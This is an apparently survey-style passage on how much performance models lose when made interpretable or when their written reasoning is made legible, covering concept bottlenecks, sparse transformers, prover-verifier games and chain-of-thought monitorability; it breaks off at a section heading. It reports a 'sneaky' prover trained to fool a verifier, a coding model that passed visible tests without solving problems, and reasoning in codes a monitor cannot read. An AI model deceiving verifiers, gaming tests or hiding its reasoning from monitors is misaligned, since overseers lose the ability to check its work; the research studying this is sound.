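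The argument has another gap, because people can describe distinctions they don't understand. Suppose researchers find a direction in a network's activations that changes the network's behaviour whenever the value along it exceeds some threshold. They can write down the direction and the threshold in a few pages of numbers, so the distinction has a finite description and belongs to *D*. If nobody can say what it means, it also belongs to *X*. The indescribable distinctions that Cantor's theorem guarantees are therefore different in kind from the alien concepts that a search for uninterpreted patterns might find, and proving that such distinctions exist doesn't make those concepts any more likely.

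Pierucci and colleagues have better reasons for thinking that *X* might not be empty. Theorems about what neural networks can compute place conditions on the functions, such as continuity, but none requires that the intermediate steps make sense to people. Some systems also learn from signals that people have few words for. An electronic nose records how an array of gas sensors responds over time, and a network trained on such recordings may rely on differences between smells that no language has a word for. Its cognition would then be alien because of its sensors, even if a dog or a person were better at the task.

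## Experiments that build interpretability into the model

The constraint argument doesn't establish how much performance a model loses when people must be able to follow it. To measure this loss, researchers train one model with that restriction and one without it, then compare how well the two models do the same task.

### Tables of data

For years the best-known illustration of this supposed trade-off was a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme manager David Gunning presented it at a conference, according to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*. It showed deep networks as the most accurate and least understandable method, and decision trees as the least accurate and most understandable. Rudin pointed out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that the chart was not based on data. It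 is therefore evidence that many people in the field believed in a trade-off at the time, not that one existed.

Actual comparisons on tables of data, where each row is a case and each column a fact about it, show a smaller and less regular loss of performance. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores for seven data sets on a scale from 0 to 1 (macro F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and counts every class equally). XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had the best score on six of them. The better of two simple models, a single decision tree and a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the columns), came within 0.045 of XGBoost on five data sets and trailed it by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two. The choice of simple model could matter a great deal. On one data set the logistic regression scored only 0.358, while the tree scored 0.932 and XGBoost 0.974.

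XNNTab is a neural network with internal features that people can read. It matched or beat an ordinary neural network on six data sets and trailed by 0.001 on the seventh. It trailed XGBoost by at most 0.064. The standard deviation of scores between runs was as high as 0.032, so some of the smaller gaps may be noise.

Results from credit and health look similar. In *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner* (2023), a readable rule model performed almost as well as XGBoost and clearly better than a plain decision tree. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks, in which opaque combinations of models were more accurate than interpretable models, but only by a limited amount.

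A small advantage in accuracy may also matter less than it seems to. At the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, a team trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications. Neural networks were the most accurate. But another model, a readable set of rules, included a rule to send patients with asthma home, even though asthma makes pneumonia far more dangerous. The hospital had routinely put these patients in intensive care, where they did so well that the records made asthma look protective. The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern, but their accuracy on those records didn't reveal it.

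Part of the trade-off is in training time rather than accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found that the ones that explicitly search for a sparse structure take significantly longer to train.

Rudin, who builds rule-based models for fields such as prison sentencing and medical diagnosis, argues that a smooth trade-off like DARPA's is atypical when the data have meaningful features. The near-ties end with data such as photographs, where a single pixel means almost nothing, unlike a column for income. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reply that researchers spent decades designing features by hand for images and language, with inadequate results, until deep networks learned their own. They infer that these domains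 contain patterns too complex for simple models. Their argument has the same weakness as Cheng's appeal to expert systems. For images, Rudin keeps the deep network and makes part of it readable.

### Concept bottlenecks

The best-studied design of this kind is the concept bottleneck. A network first turns an input *x*, such as a photograph of a bird, into scores for concepts that people have named, such as wing colour or beak shape. A second and usually simpler function then computes the answer from those scores alone:

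*ĉ* = *h*(*x*), *y* = *g*(*ĉ*)

Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the answer. The photograph can affect the answer only through the concept scores *ĉ*, so a person can read them, correct a wrong one and see whether the answer changes.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested the design on bird photographs and knee X-rays and found it about as accurate as standard networks on both. On the birds, the bottleneck came closest to the standard network's accuracy when both stages were trained together. On the X-rays, a bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data did about as well as a standard model trained on all of it. But the bottleneck also learned from concept labels, which the standard model never received, so this result doesn't show that interpretability by itself reduces the data needed.

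A bottleneck model can also stay accurate by letting its concept scores carry extra information, which researchers call leakage. Suppose that two species of bird match on every concept in the list. If the scores reflected only those concepts, the model could not tell the species apart. But the scores are decimals, so the network could learn to output 0.91 for "yellow wing" for one species and 0.97 for the other. The second stage would then get both species right, but the "yellow wing" score would no longer mean only that the wing is yellow. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that a weaker form of leakage occurs even when each concept can only be 0 or 1.

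*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) argues that a leaky model gains accuracy by undermining its concepts, which may make it unsafe for clinical use. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a vector, often match the accuracy of unrestricted networks. However, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that they may be less interpretable than ordinary bottleneck models, since a vector has more room for extra information. If so, comparing accuracies alone understates the trade-off between accuracy and legibility, because the more accurate model is less legible than its labels suggest.

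*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) disputes this. When the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is, a leaky model can be more accurate with several concepts corrected by a person than a strict model is with all of them corrected. The paper finds that traditional measures don't rate the leaky model as less interpretable, and it calls the claim that leaky models are less interpretable unfalsifiable until someone specifies a definition of interpretability. That is a fair complaint about the measures, but a reader who takes "yellow wing: 0.97" at face value would still be wrong about how the model told the two species apart.

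How much accuracy a text classifier loses by being interpretable depends heavily on the method used to build it. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) compares concept-based classifiers with an ordinary fine-tuned GPT-2 on four data sets. Earlier concept-based methods were between 1.3 and 16.4 percentage points less accurate than GPT-2. The paper's own method was competitive with GPT-2 once it included a step that corrects the concept labels.

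### Weight-sparse transformers

A concept bottleneck makes one set of intermediate values readable, but the network that computes them remains as opaque as before. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to simplify the whole computation. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind almost all language models, on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections to trace.

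Training begins with an ordinary, dense network. After every update, the program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. The number it keeps usually shrinks over the first half of training, and the sparsest models end up with about one weight in 1,000.

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 tasks that each offer two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it, with a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the correct continuation. They removed neurons and channels by freezing them at their average activation, and measured a circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights, or edges, between those that remained. Sparse models needed circuits about 16 times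 smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well.

A small circuit may still be hard to understand, so the team spent about a day studying each of three circuits that looked simple. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

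Another circuit tracks whether a list is inside another list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If this explanation is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model miss the outer bracket. The sparse model did make that mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This result is more convincing than the edge count because an explanation of the sparse model also predicted errors in unconstrained models.

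The experiment also traces a frontier of the kind defined earlier. For a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while holding the number of nonzero weights constant moved the frontier outwards, with better predictions of code and smaller circuits. Longer training improved the predictions but generally enlarged the circuits. When Gao and colleagues tested how well each node could work as a simple on-off switch, models of a given size generally did better with more nonzero weights, the reverse of the result for circuit size.

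The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second when multiplying blocks, but about 60 trillion for everything else. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement but think networks with this kind of sparsity can never be as efficient as dense ones.

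How much performance a model loses by being legible therefore depends on what the comparison holds equal. If a sparse and a dense model are matched on loss, they perform equally well by construction, and the comparison shows only how their circuits differ. If they are given the same computing budget, the sparse model would perform roughly as well as a dense model given 0.1% to 1% of that budget.

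### Does sparsity make models understandable?

In a February 2026 follow-up, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori repeated the main results but also presented evidence that the small circuits do not reflect the model's true computation. Gao and colleagues had shown that removing a circuit ruins performance on its task, but they acknowledged that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, which replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other texts instead of with an average.

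In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing tasks in advance. They set one weight at a time to zero, found the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect while applying to no more than half of the text.

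Rules passed reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model. In a pair of models with the same architecture, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse one and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that works.

Researchers can also restrict activations instead of weights, and this seems to cost much less. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 five-layer models on simple children's stories. They varied the width *M* of certain layers and the number *K* of neurons that could be active in each of those layers at once. The loss closely followed

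*L*(*M*, *K*) = 1.696 × *M*^−0.038 × *K*^−0.015

According to this formula, cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers about 2.3 times wider cancels the increase.

To test whether the neurons were readable, the researchers had a language model describe each one from the texts that activated it most. The language model then used the description to guess which new texts would activate the neuron. It was right 87% of the time for a sparse model and 61% for a dense model with the same loss, where chance would be 50%. The sparse model was more readable without performing worse, but it needed 8,192 neurons in each of these layers, compared with 1,024 in the dense model.

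Two other papers also report designs that lose little performance. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), an interpretable model made of specialized subnetworks predicted text almost as well as a standard model of the same type, with up to 555 million weights active at once. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes the attention of an already trained model sparse without raising its original loss. This avoids training a new model, but leaves the rest of the network dense.

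### Language models with named concepts

The largest experiment combines a concept bottleneck with a full language model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. It is a diffusion model, which fills in masked words instead of always writing the next one. Just before the output, the model splits its activations into three parts:

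*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

Here *k* comes from a library of more than 33,000 human-labeled concepts, *u* comes from concepts the model learned on its own, and *ε* is what neither captures. Since the last step only adds these terms, one can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to each word.

In a smaller trial, the team removed *ε* so that everything had to pass through the concepts, but they restored it because the model lost too much capability. Even with *ε*, the concepts accounted for about 88% of the output scores before instruction training, but this figure includes concepts without human labels. The design also does not explain how the rest of the network computes the concepts.

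The scores of Steerling-8B against other open models of similar size, in percent, are as follows.

| Model | Base model, average of 7 tests | After instruction training, average of 6 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

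Steerling-8B scores about 6 points below the other models' average as a base model and 12 points below after instruction training. Madsen and colleagues call it competitive because the other base models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. These gaps don't measure how much interpretability reduces performance, because the models also learned from different data. The team traced some of Steerling's weaknesses to problems unrelated to interpretability: a poor masking schedule and too little mathematics and code.

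Their smaller experiments are better controlled. They trained ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module, across a thousandfold range of compute. They conclude that the module imposes a small performance penalty that doesn't grow with scale. One reason to expect this is that the module takes up about 89% of all parameters when the rest of the network has 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The team acknowledges that this shrinking share also makes the trend look better than it is, because performance improves faster while the module's burden on the model is falling.

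All four interpretability measures also improved with compute, including how well the words each concept promotes match its label. As in the earlier example of rich and poor laboratories, a developer with a fixed budget could still face a trade-off, and there was one in the trial without *ε*.

None of these experiments reaches the scale of the best current models, so any reduction in performance at that scale can only be extrapolated. The better of two curves fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, but the actual loss was 2.72. An error of that size could hide a modest reduction in performance, or one that grows slowly with scale.

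The distance is much greater for weight-sparse models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still describes keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge. Gao and colleagues hope to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020, but consider frontier models out of reach for their method. They also say that more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, more efficient sparse training would not be enough to make those models understandable.

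## Experiments that change how readable written reasoning is

Developers can also keep an ordinary network and train it to write its reasoning differently. The computation behind the text stays as opaque as before, so these experiments measure only how much performance the model loses by writing readably.

### Prover-verifier games

Later researchers usually start from an experiment reported in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), though its models are long out of date. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct made nearly twice as many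 errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

To keep the solutions readable, the team set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier pre-trained with about a thousandth as much computation. The verifier reads a problem and a proposed solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The prover earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it plays the helpful role and incorrect ones when it plays the sneaky role. Training alternates between the two models. The verifier learns to tell correct from incorrect solutions, including those that fooled it in earlier rounds, and then the prover learns to convince the new verifier.

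In the ideal outcome, the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier accepts them (completeness), and no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept an incorrect solution (soundness).

The reward works as follows. Let *V*′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role, including this one. Then

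*R* = *V*′ if *V*′ > 0 and the solution suits the role,
*R* = −*V*′ if *V*′ > 0 and it does not,
*R* = −1 if *V*′ ≤ 0.

Suppose the verifier gives the helpful prover's four solutions scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5. If the first solution is correct and the second is wrong, their rewards are 1.5 and −0.5. The other two each receive −1, even if they are correct. A correct but unconvincing solution can therefore receive a lower reward than a wrong but mildly convincing one.

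In the main human test, 75 people gave 15,983 judgments on a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on, and by the end its solutions were as legible as those of the starting model, which had learned from derivations written by people. However, its accuracy had improved only half as much as it did with training for correctness alone, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the final accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% with training for correctness alone, which would imply a starting accuracy of about 40%.

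Several features of the experiment could have enlarged this gap. The reward ranks convincing the verifier above being correct. A version that put correctness first trained less well, perhaps because the two roles developed distinct styles and the verifier could learn to recognize the style instead of the error. One network also played both roles, which Kirchner and colleagues suspect is why the helpful prover became less accurate towards the end of each round. The model also had to use the same text to work out its answer and to prove it. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that one model could work freely while another rewrites the result, and say their estimate of the trade-off may be too pessimistic.

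The size of the verifier mattered too. With a verifier ten times smaller, training was unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. With one as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was again poor. The team could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems. They also acknowledged that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more readable, though they knew of no principled way to choose when. The experiment therefore shows a few achievable combinations of accuracy and legibility, but not the best legibility possible at each level of accuracy.

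The 45-second limit also favours short solutions. Given ten minutes, a reader might have been able to follow a solution that worked through the problem in three different ways, but would still have struggled with one that had become unintelligible.

Kim and Lee tested a proposal by Kirchner and colleagues to split the work between two models. They trained a solver, based on the small model Llama 2 7B, purely for correctness. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's solution so that a verifier could check it, and earned reward only if it kept the solver's answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translator 56.9%. A single prover, trained much as in the original game, scored 22.3%.

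So the tax almost disappeared, although the system now has to write each solution twice. Kim and Lee point out that their single prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which could account for much of its low score. They also ran no tests with human readers, but they observed that the translations became shorter and more structured over the rounds, which is only indirect evidence of better legibility.

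### Rewarding a consistent language

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for answering correctly and for keeping its reasoning in a marked section. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its chains of thought were hard to read, partly because they sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

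For the successor, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first trained the model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. It then added a language-consistency reward to the reward for correct answers:

*R*_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought)

A chain of thought with 900 English words and 100 Chinese ones earns 0.9 if the target is English.

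To measure the effect on performance, DeepSeek trained a seven-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. The model's language stayed consistent with the reward, but it gradually mixed languages more without it. The reward left mathematics performance about the same and made coding performance slightly worse. DeepSeek kept it because people prefer the more readable text.

The loss in accuracy was small, but the reward required little, since even a string of random English words would earn it in full. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy a model would lose if its argument had to be easier to follow. The loss may also be larger in other languages. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that OLMo-3-7B-Think, another small model, kept to the right language in English and Russian, but in other languages its consistency fell rapidly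 as mathematics problems became harder. If a model switches out of a language because it reasons less well in it, forcing it to stay could lower accuracy by more than DeepSeek observed.

Training for correct answers does not always make reasoning harder to use. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can improve monitorability without rewarding it. Allowing longer texts during training may reduce these gains even when it improves performance, and training on excessively hard problems barely improves monitorability. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* also tested a method that uses several other models as listeners, in the same experiment mentioned earlier where correctness-only training reduced legibility by 2.1 points. This method improved accuracy and kept the average legibility score at 94.1, so it was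 possible in that setting to raise accuracy without reducing legibility.

### Reasoning that trains a model well

Companies often train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked whether the written reasoning that helps most in this training is also the easiest for people to understand.

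One study used questions about which events in a short passage happened at the same time. For each of 3,798 training questions, the researchers prepared four kinds of reasoning: the original text from DeepSeek R1, a summary of that text in under 100 words, an explanation written after the fact, and a correct derivation built by a program that extracted the relevant facts. They trained four small Llama and Qwen models on each kind and tested them on 950 new questions.

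R1's original reasoning produced the highest accuracy in all four models except Qwen3-8B, and the program's derivations did worse than the summaries and explanations. Human readers ranked the types in the opposite order. For each type, 25 people (100 in all) read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5.

| What people rated | R1's reasoning | Summaries | Explanations | Program's derivations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
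| Could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The differences between R1's reasoning and the program's derivations were statistically significant on every measure. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should choose which reasoning to train models on by its effect on performance, and produce separate explanations for users.

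But the four kinds of text differ in more than readability. R1's reasoning is much longer and includes attempts, checks and corrections, which may teach a small model something that a bare list of facts doesn't. A fairer test would compare a confusing and a clear version of the same long text. The participants also rated R1's reasoning above the middle of the scale, so they found it tiring but not incomprehensible. And each question depends on only one or two facts, so the task doesn't need a long chain of thought. The results show that the most readable texts can be poor training material, but not that making R1's reasoning clearer would have made it less useful.

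### Does illegible text do any work?

Some reasoning is far harder to read than R1's usual output. OpenAI's o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* notes that GPT-5 has also produced gibberish. If such text helps a model reach correct answers, requiring readable reasoning could reduce performance.

In one experiment from Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), R1 answered 100 difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond three times each, without the usual answer choices. GPT-4o then graded how illegible the reasoning was. The average score was 4.3, and about a fifth of the texts scored 7 or more, which often meant complete gibberish.

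These results came from a copy of R1 run by an outside hosting company. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code and a different host. The average illegibility score fell to 2.28, and no text scored above 5. The second copy was also more accurate, with 40.5% of answers correct and 28.8% wrong, compared with 36.6% and 40.3% for the first. On questions where the first copy's average illegibility score was at least 7, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the second copy's.

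The most likely explanation is that the first host set up the model badly, which made its reasoning both worse and harder to read. Jose found the new results "pretty convincing" and accepted that some of the paper's claims no longer have good evidence behind them. Jose added that the grader may have scored some texts as too illegible when they were legible but hard to follow.

Jose still thinks that other results in the paper show models making some use of illegible text. One way to test this is to keep only the readable parts of a chain of thought and see whether accuracy falls. But even a large fall would be hard to interpret. The model would have to continue from text with gaps, which was rare in its training, and that alone might lower its accuracy.

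Whether such text helps also depends on what it is compared with, as Jose and nostalgebraist worked out in their exchange. Suppose a model gets 30% of answers right without a strange passage, 40% with it, and 45% when it writes the same step clearly. The passage helps compared with deleting it, but requiring clear reasoning would raise accuracy by five points. To test whether legibility lowers accuracy, one has to compare illegible reasoning with the best legible reasoning the model can produce. Jose made a rough comparison of this kind by sampling 100 answers to each of 100 questions. More legible attempts were more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others, with very little correlation overall.

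Why the odd text appears is still disputed. It could be a shorthand that packs more meaning into fewer words, as a person's private notes do. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* doubts this for o3, because an efficient code would hardly repeat the same word several times in a row. On that view, o3's language drifted because nothing in its training rewarded it for writing as people do. A third possibility is that even meaningless words help by giving the model more time for latent reasoning, since the network runs again for each extra word. Removing drift would not hurt performance, but removing shorthand might hurt it a good deal. Words that only give the model more time could be replaced by readable ones with little loss, provided that the model learned to use those in the same way.

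### Penalties for length

Companies pay for every word a model writes, so they have a reason to train for brevity. In an October 2026 experiment, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (*Monitorability Is Trainable*) penalized GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for long reasoning. They applied the penalty only when the answer was correct, so the model gained nothing by shortening reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

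A language model graded the reasoning for legibility and coverage, using the 0-to-4 scales that Emmons and colleagues introduced. The researchers combined the grades by taking the square root of their product. For example, reasoning with a legibility of 4 and a coverage of 3 scores √(4 × 3) ≈ 3.46.

| Test | Before | After 100 steps of training | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
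| AIME (mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The loss was moderate and largest on the science questions. The researchers attribute it to missing steps, as expected when a model learns to write less. On GPQA Diamond, the average chain of thought shrank from about 71 sentences to 24. The researchers also used the method of Du and colleagues to find passages that changed the probability of the model's final answer by at least ten percentage points. The share of chains of thought with at least one such passage fell only from 41.9% to 37.4%, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Much of what the model stopped writing may therefore have had little effect on its answers, although a reader could still have needed it to follow the argument.

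### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues then tried to reverse the loss with a second kind of training. It rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the output that follows it. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the chain of thought and *O* the output. The conditional mutual information is

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = E[log (*P*(*O* | *X*, *Z*) / *P*(*O* | *X*))]

where E is the average over many prompts and replies. It measures how much the chain of thought reduces one's uncertainty about the output, beyond what the prompt already reveals. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no to a question and its chain of thought settles which, the mutual information is log 2, or one bit. If the output is the same whatever the chain of thought contains, the mutual information is zero.

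To estimate it, the program samples *n* chains of thought and outputs for the same prompt. It then calculates how likely the model is to produce each output *oᵢ* after its own chain of thought *zᵢ*, and how likely it is on average after all *n* of them:

*rᵢ* = (1 / |*oᵢ*|) × [log π(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zᵢ*) − log ((1/*n*) Σₖ π(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zₖ*))]

Here π is the probability the model assigns, and |*oᵢ*| is the length of the output. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after three others. The average is 0.25, so the term in brackets is log 3.2, or about 1.16. If the probability were the same after all four, the reward would be zero.

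This requires no human labels, but it doesn't reward legibility directly. An earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), proves that mutual information between the chain of thought and the output is necessary but not sufficient for a reader to learn anything about the output. For any property *Y* of the output, such as whether a program really solves the task, reading the chain of thought *Z* can raise even an ideal reader's accuracy by at most √(2*I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*)). If that information is 0.02 in natural units, the gain can't exceed 20 percentage points. But a chain of thought in a secret code could have high mutual information with the output and still be useless to anyone without the key.

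The October experiment therefore limits how far the model may change which outputs follow from a given chain of thought, which penalizes it for giving old words new meanings. The experiment also focuses the reward on the less informative chains of thought, since the model could otherwise raise the average by making clear ones even clearer.

This training started from the model after 200 steps of the length penalty. On GPQA Diamond, it recovered 56% of the loss in the combined score and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On MMLU-Pro it recovered 42% and kept 82%, and on AIME it recovered 24% and kept 73%. The researchers report that it preserved or improved task performance on MMLU-Pro and AIME. The reasoning did become longer, which fits the finding in *Monitoring Monitorability* that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor.

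However, rewarding the model for every word it wrote was competitive with the new method in this experiment, so much of the recovery may have come from length alone. The method's advantage is clearer in tests of how models respond to harmful requests, where it made the outcome easier to predict from partial reasoning even though the chains of thought became shorter. On one of these tests, HarmBench, the method raised a monitor's balanced accuracy from 63.8% to 74.6%, while rewarding length reduced it to 58.6%.

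A coding experiment began with a small model that earlier training had taught to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. The share of programs that also passed a hidden test rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, compared with 26.5% when the researchers rewarded length instead. Most of this gain came from steering the model back to correct solutions it could already write. The experiment shows that more informative reasoning and better performance can go together, but a model that starts out damaged has unusual room to improve in both.

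### The costs compared

| Experiment | What changed | Effect on performance | Effect on readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Solutions had to convince a small verifier | About 60% correct instead of 80% | People judged solutions as well as at the start |
| Kim and Lee | A second model rewrote the solution | 56.9% correct instead of 57.0% | No test with people |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Reward for a consistent language | Mathematics comparable, coding slightly worse | Language stayed stable |
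| Bhambri and colleagues | Training on a program's derivations instead of R1's reasoning | Lower accuracy in three of four models | Ease of following steps 4.84 instead of 3.46 out of 5 |
| *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* | Same model from a different host | 40.5% correct instead of 36.6% | Illegibility 2.28 instead of 4.31 |
| Anwar and colleagues | Reward for informative reasoning after a length penalty | Preserved or improved on two tests, for about 20% of the saved text on the third | 56% of the lost score recovered on that third test |

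The effect of making written reasoning more readable ranged from a 20-percentage-point loss in performance to a gain, but the experiments measured performance in different units. The largest loss came from the experiment that placed the most demands on a single text, which had to help the model find the answer and also persuade a much weaker reader. The loss was close to zero when another model did the rewriting or when the reasoning only had to stay in one language.

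The measures of readability differ just as much. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* recommends judging reasoning by how well weaker models can use it. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) cuts off a solution before its answer and asks another model to predict where it is heading. A solution could do well on this test because it is clear, or because it reveals the answer early.

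None of these measures shows that the text is faithful. In Kirchner and colleagues' test, people judge whether a solution is correct, which they can do without knowing how the model found it. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the solver's answer, but a translator could reach that answer with a different argument. Bhambri and colleagues used "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the passage the question was about, and the language reward only counts words.

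Because of this omission, the experiments may understate how much accuracy is lost by making reasoning legible. A developer can always get readable text with almost no loss of accuracy by letting a model work in any way and having it write a tidy explanation afterwards. That shortcut doesn't work if the explanation must also describe the computation that produced the answer, and nobody has measured the loss of accuracy under that requirement.

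Mutual information comes closest, because it depends on whether the model's output changes with the text. Before training, the model in the coding experiment often described a general solution and then wrote a program that only stored the expected answers. After training, the description matched the program more often, and the text had more influence on the output. In the tests with harmful requests, Anwar and colleagues found no increase in that influence, even though readers could predict the model's behaviour better.

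## Experiments with reasoning in activations instead of words

People who train a model to write more clearly assume that it will keep reasoning in writing. Some researchers would rather have it reason in its activations, called latent reasoning, and write less or nothing before it answers. Written reasoning is slow and expensive. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, add that most words in a chain of thought only keep the text fluent while a few require difficult planning, yet a model spends nearly the same computation on each. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, hope that latent reasoning could capture spatial thinking and physical intuition, which people struggle to put into words.

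A model that reasons in activations leaves nothing for a person to read unless researchers can decode them. These experiments therefore measure how much performance a developer gains by giving up some or all of the written reasoning.

### The bandwidth argument

Simple arithmetic seems to support Cheng's claim that a model loses information when it turns activations into words. Choosing one of *N* items conveys at most log₂ *N* bits, so a word-piece from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits. The activations behind that choice might be a vector of 8,192 sixteen-bit numbers, which can hold 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits, nearly 8,000 times as much.

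But a model may use only part of a vector's capacity. A sixteen-bit number has 65,536 possible values, but if the next layer responds only to whether the number is positive, it conveys a single bit. To show that words hold a model back, researchers have to show that the model does better when it can pass on the whole vector.

At each position in the text, a transformer can use the activations it computed for earlier positions as well as the words themselves. But it can send the result of a late layer back to an early one only by writing a word. This limits how many steps the model can carry out in a row more than how much earlier information it can use.

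The full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026, still writes its reasoning as text, but it carries more information forward by combining each new word with the final activations from the previous position. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, a small model of this kind wrote shorter solutions to mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but the difference in length disappeared after instruction training. The study also didn't test whether adding layers would have shortened the solutions as much.

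### Why long computations need written steps

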